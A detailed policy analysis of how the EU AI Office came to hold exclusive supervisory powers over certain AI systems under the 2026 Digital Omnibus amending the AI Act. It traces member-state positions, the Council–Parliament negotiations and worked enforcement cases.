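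It is unclear how far the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The presidency's 2023 draft had a similar exemption in its definition of a general-purpose model. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts the incidents outside the Office's powers. The Commission can reasonably reply that the final Act requires developers to assess systemic risks arising from "the development" of a model, words that the presidency's draft did not contain. The exemption also offers less protection if the model involved was already on the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to say.

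At the same briefing, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. Several civil society organisations wrote to EU leaders that month to ask for the full range of powers. They said that the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those claims.

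The AI Office has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The copyright requests alone have gone to almost as many companies as the safety unit has employees.

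## How far would member states let the AI Office supervise AI systems?

In 2026, member states agreed to give the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. But they secured exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities can ask the Office to investigate a system in its remit, but they cannot take over if it declines.

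### Article 75 before and after the Commission's proposal

The 2024 Act already gave the Office some responsibility for AI systems. Under Article 75, the Office had the powers of a market surveillance authority over a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The article did not call these powers exclusive, although one of the Act's explanatory recitals said that supervision of such systems should take place at EU level. The article's heading referred to "general-purpose AI systems", such as chatbots, so it was unclear whether the Office's powers covered a model developer's more specialised products.

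On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed making the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, except systems related to products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The Office would also be the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A later implementing act would define the Office's powers to investigate and fine.

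Commission officials defended the plan to the Antici Group on 15 December, in slides that the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. They said the Office would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill by moving existing staff. If the work stayed at national level, governments would need an estimated 117 posts in total, or just over four per country.

Centralising this supervision probably saves staff, because few companies develop general-purpose models and 27 authorities would otherwise each need people who understand them. But the estimate came from the Commission, which was asking for the power. The Commission also told governments their authorities would still need staff to supervise other AI systems, so they could not expect to cut many existing jobs.

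Delegations also asked whether the Office would be independent enough and whether it would become an agency. The Commission replied that it already enforced competition law and other digital laws without an agency. It added that the Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence requirements for national authorities did not apply. This is a defensible reading of the Act but a weak answer to the concern, because those requirements exist due to the powers authorities have over companies, and the Office would have the same powers.

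### The governments' comments of February 2026

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains governments' written comments on Article 75. Before they replied, the Cypriot presidency had excluded critical infrastructure from the Office's remit. It had also extended the remit to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same "undertaking", so that a developer could not avoid the Office by using a subsidiary.

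Many of the comments were preliminary. Germany was still examining the proposal, and Estonia's parliament had yet to scrutinise its government's "initial thoughts". France entered a general reservation on Article 75 and the articles that would follow it, meaning it had not yet taken a position.

Estonia and Poland invoked subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Estonia said exclusive competence for the AI Office would restrict national sovereignty and would apply regardless of a system's risk or cross-border impact. It asked why national authorities would be insufficient and proposed limiting the Office to cases with a cross-border element.

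Poland saw technical and organisational advantages in a central supervisor, but feared that if a few model developers came to dominate the market, most supervision would in effect move to the EU level. It also warned that the Office could gain access to sensitive data that public institutions hold on millions of people. Still, Poland wanted the law to cover companies that put their models and products into separate legal entities to avoid the Office's supervision. The Czech Republic and Italy found the word "undertaking" too unclear for this purpose, and Italy suggested referring to a corporate group instead.

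The Netherlands pointed out that if the Office had exclusive competence and decided not to pursue a case, a national authority that suspected a breach could not intervene. The Dutch government expected the problem to grow as general-purpose models become easier for small organisations to develop, because those organisations' products would move into the Office's remit. It also objected that the Office might lack expertise in some fields and could end up inspecting government premises.

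The Netherlands therefore wanted the Office to supervise only the duties of providers, not those of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. For systems used in public benefits, policing, migration and justice, it proposed that national authorities keep their powers alongside the Office.

Austria objected to the AI Office supervising police forces, border and asylum authorities, and courts. A market surveillance authority can see an organisation's internal processes and data, so Austria argued that it must be impossible for anyone to use that access to interfere with these bodies. In Austria's view, no EU authority could meet this condition, least of all one that was not independent of political functions. Austria also thought police forces would probably develop their own general-purpose models, which would bring them directly under the Office. It also wanted national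 authorities to keep enforcing the Act's bans.

Germany supported part of the plan. It favoured central supervision of AI in very large platforms and search engines, considered it important for the Office to oversee systems from developers of models with systemic risk, and recognised that the proposal could reduce the burden on national authorities. But it opposed displacing established regulators, particularly the financial supervisors responsible for credit scoring and insurance. Germany called it arbitrary to choose the supervisor by who developed the model rather than by the risk the system poses. This criticism is fair, but the rule has a practical reason, which is that a single supervisor can trace a fault between the model and the product if one company made both.

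Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, defended the country-of-origin principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it is established. It proposed that the Office should supervise AI in very large platforms and search engines only if the authority in the company's country of establishment had not acted on the same infringement. It also wanted to see whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked before the Commission gained more powers. Most other governments had less to gain from this, since Irish regulators would have had the first chance to act on many services used across the EU.

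Sweden was concerned about resources, because requests for help from the Office could disrupt a national authority's own work. It also did not think the Office should be able to demand measures beyond that authority's normal powers. EU market surveillance rules already let an authority refuse a request that would significantly impair its own activities, and Sweden wanted authorities to have an equivalent right to refuse requests from the Office.

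Spain objected to the Commission both assessing and policing the same systems, though not to the extent of the Office's competence. The Commission had proposed to carry out any outside assessments that systems in the Office's remit needed before sale, so it might later have to investigate a product it had approved. Spain said this could significantly undermine the Commission's independence, and suggested that the Commission should meet the same requirements as other assessors. Spain did not consider the issue a red line.

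Slovakia welcomed the presidency's changes, which would give national authorities a greater role when the Office's decisions affected their markets. It also supported the option for the Office to delegate investigations to national authorities. But it wanted these authorities to be able to raise concerns without waiting for the Office to ask.

### The Council's answer

The presidency extended the list of exceptions in its third compromise text (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). Coreper agreed the negotiating mandate on 13 March, just over two weeks after the deadline for comments. The mandate kept the Office's competence exclusive.

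| | AI Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Council mandate, 2026 | Final regulation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built on the provider's own model | The Office has powers, but the article does not call them exclusive | Exclusive competence | Exclusive, including for providers in the same undertaking | As in the mandate |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | No special rule in Article 75 | Exclusive competence | Exclusive competence | Exclusive competence |
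| Exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model | None listed | Regulated products | Regulated products, critical infrastructure, administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions | As in the mandate, but narrower for financial institutions |
| Deployers | No separate rule | No separate rule | Under the Office only if they are the provider or belong to its undertaking | As in the mandate |
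| Detailed investigation powers | General market surveillance rules | Later implementing act | In the law, with further detail in implementing acts | In the law, with implementing acts on limited points |
| If a national authority suspects a breach | No set procedure for asking the Office to act | No set procedure | It may ask the Office to assess the matter | It may ask, and the Office must reply within four months |

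Austria got most of what it wanted for courts, because the exception for the administration of justice applies no matter who provides the system. But the exception for police and border authorities covers only systems they provide themselves. If a police force buys a system from a company that built it on the company's own model, the Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises how the police use the system.

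The limit on deployers also met one of the main Dutch demands. A town council does not come under the Office's supervision simply because it uses a developer's chatbot. If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist the Office. But the Council did not accept the Netherlands' request to exclude systems for deciding on public benefits, or Austria's request to exclude the Act's bans.

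The mandate also set out the Office's investigation powers in the law itself, with five new articles covering inspections, binding commitments, fines and companies' rights of defence. The presidency had begun this work in January, borrowing from the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). Estonia had since argued that the treaties require lawmakers to define the essential parts of such powers and do not let the Commission expand them later, while Germany had wondered whether the law needed so much detail.

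The mandate made the Commission responsible for assessments before sale but required it to entrust the work to notified bodies, the independent organisations that normally do it. This removed much of the conflict of interest that Spain had raised, although the Commission can still take the work away from a body that performs it badly. The mandate also gave national authorities the right to approach the Office on their own initiative, as Slovakia had wanted. It did not include the right to refuse requests that Sweden had sought, or Ireland's proposal on platforms.

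### The dispute with the Parliament

On 25 March, the Parliament confirmed that it wanted to remove the Office's exclusivity so that national authorities could step in when the Office took no enforcement action. This would have closed the gap the Netherlands had described. In a note of 17 April, the Council of the European Union called this the only difference between the two institutions' approaches to the Office's powers. The presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept the Parliament's approach, five weeks after they had agreed the opposite. It warned that negotiators would then have to clarify how action by national authorities related to action by the Office.

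There were good arguments for and against letting national authorities open a case when the AI Office chose not to. An office with few staff has to choose its cases, and a national authority may care more about a harm that affects mainly its own country. But the Office may have a good reason not to act, such as weak evidence. If any of 27 authorities could then open its own case, companies would lose much of the benefit of having one supervisor.

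Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It keeps the AI Office's competence exclusive but gives national authorities a stronger right to ask the Office to act than the Council's mandate would have.

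An authority that has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach sends the Office a request through its country's single point of contact. The request sets out the facts and the rules the company may have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of it and, within four months, either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome to the contact point.

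This procedure makes it harder for the Office to ignore a complaint, but it does not close the Dutch gap, because the authority may wait four months for a refusal and still have no power to act against the provider. The rules on serious incidents have a similar weakness. Providers of high-risk systems in the Office's remit report these incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Portugal had asked how authorities in the country where an incident happened would be involved, but the article does not require the Office to inform them.

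The Parliament had more success with a clause on resources, which it added to its own draft, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but without prejudice to the EU's budgetary procedure, so it does not guarantee the 53 posts. Austria had proposed applying the independence requirements for national authorities to the Office as well, but the new article on the Office's powers does not do so.

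No government recorded an objection to Article 75 when the Council adopted the law. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains statements only from Belgium and the Commission. Belgium supported the compromise but regretted the delay to the labelling of AI-generated content, while the Commission objected to two of its own deadlines. This is only weak evidence that governments were satisfied with the Office's new powers, because they wanted the law in place before the high-risk requirements took effect on 2 August, and reopening Article 75 could have delayed it.

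### Three cases under the final law

The Office's exclusive competence has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026). Who supervises an AI system now depends on who developed the system and its underlying model, what the system does, and whether it is part of a very large platform.

Suppose a company offers a chatbot built on its own model, and people in Poland complain that it does not tell them they are talking to a machine. Neither the Polish authority nor the authority in the country where the company is based can open a case against the company. The AI Office can investigate after a complaint or on its own initiative.

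The AI Office can demand information and inspect a company's business premises in the EU, after informing the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If the company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help, if necessary with the police. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

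As in a case about a model, the company sees the preliminary findings and may offer commitments before the Office orders it to comply or fines it. If the company ignores the order, it risks further penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The Office has to notify the Polish authority before removing the chatbot from the Polish market. A Polish company that uses the chatbot to serve its customers remains under national supervision.

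If the CV-sorting company in the earlier Dutch example builds its recruitment tool on a model that it pays an unrelated developer to use, national authorities supervise the tool and the Commission supervises the model. The Dutch authority can therefore follow the ordinary procedure against the company.

If the model developer then buys the recruitment company, the two belong to the same undertaking. The software and the risk to job applicants stay the same, but the Office becomes the provider's only supervisor because recruitment is not on the list of exceptions. The same would happen, whoever had developed the model, if the tool became part of LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. In either case, national authorities would still supervise unrelated employers that use the tool.

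The AI Office would normally supervise a credit-scoring system that a bank builds on its own general-purpose model. But credit scoring is a high-risk use directly connected with the bank's financial services, so the exception for financial institutions applies and the national financial supervisor is responsible. This answers a question Ireland asked in February. The Commission still supervises the model itself.

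If the bank instead uses the same model for an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the Office would supervise the chatbot. The final exception covers financial institutions only for systems that the Act assigns to financial supervisors, and those are high-risk systems. The Council's mandate would have left the chatbot to national authorities. The exception also does not cover a technology company that builds a credit-scoring system on its own model and sells the system to the bank. The Office supervises the company, and the financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the system.
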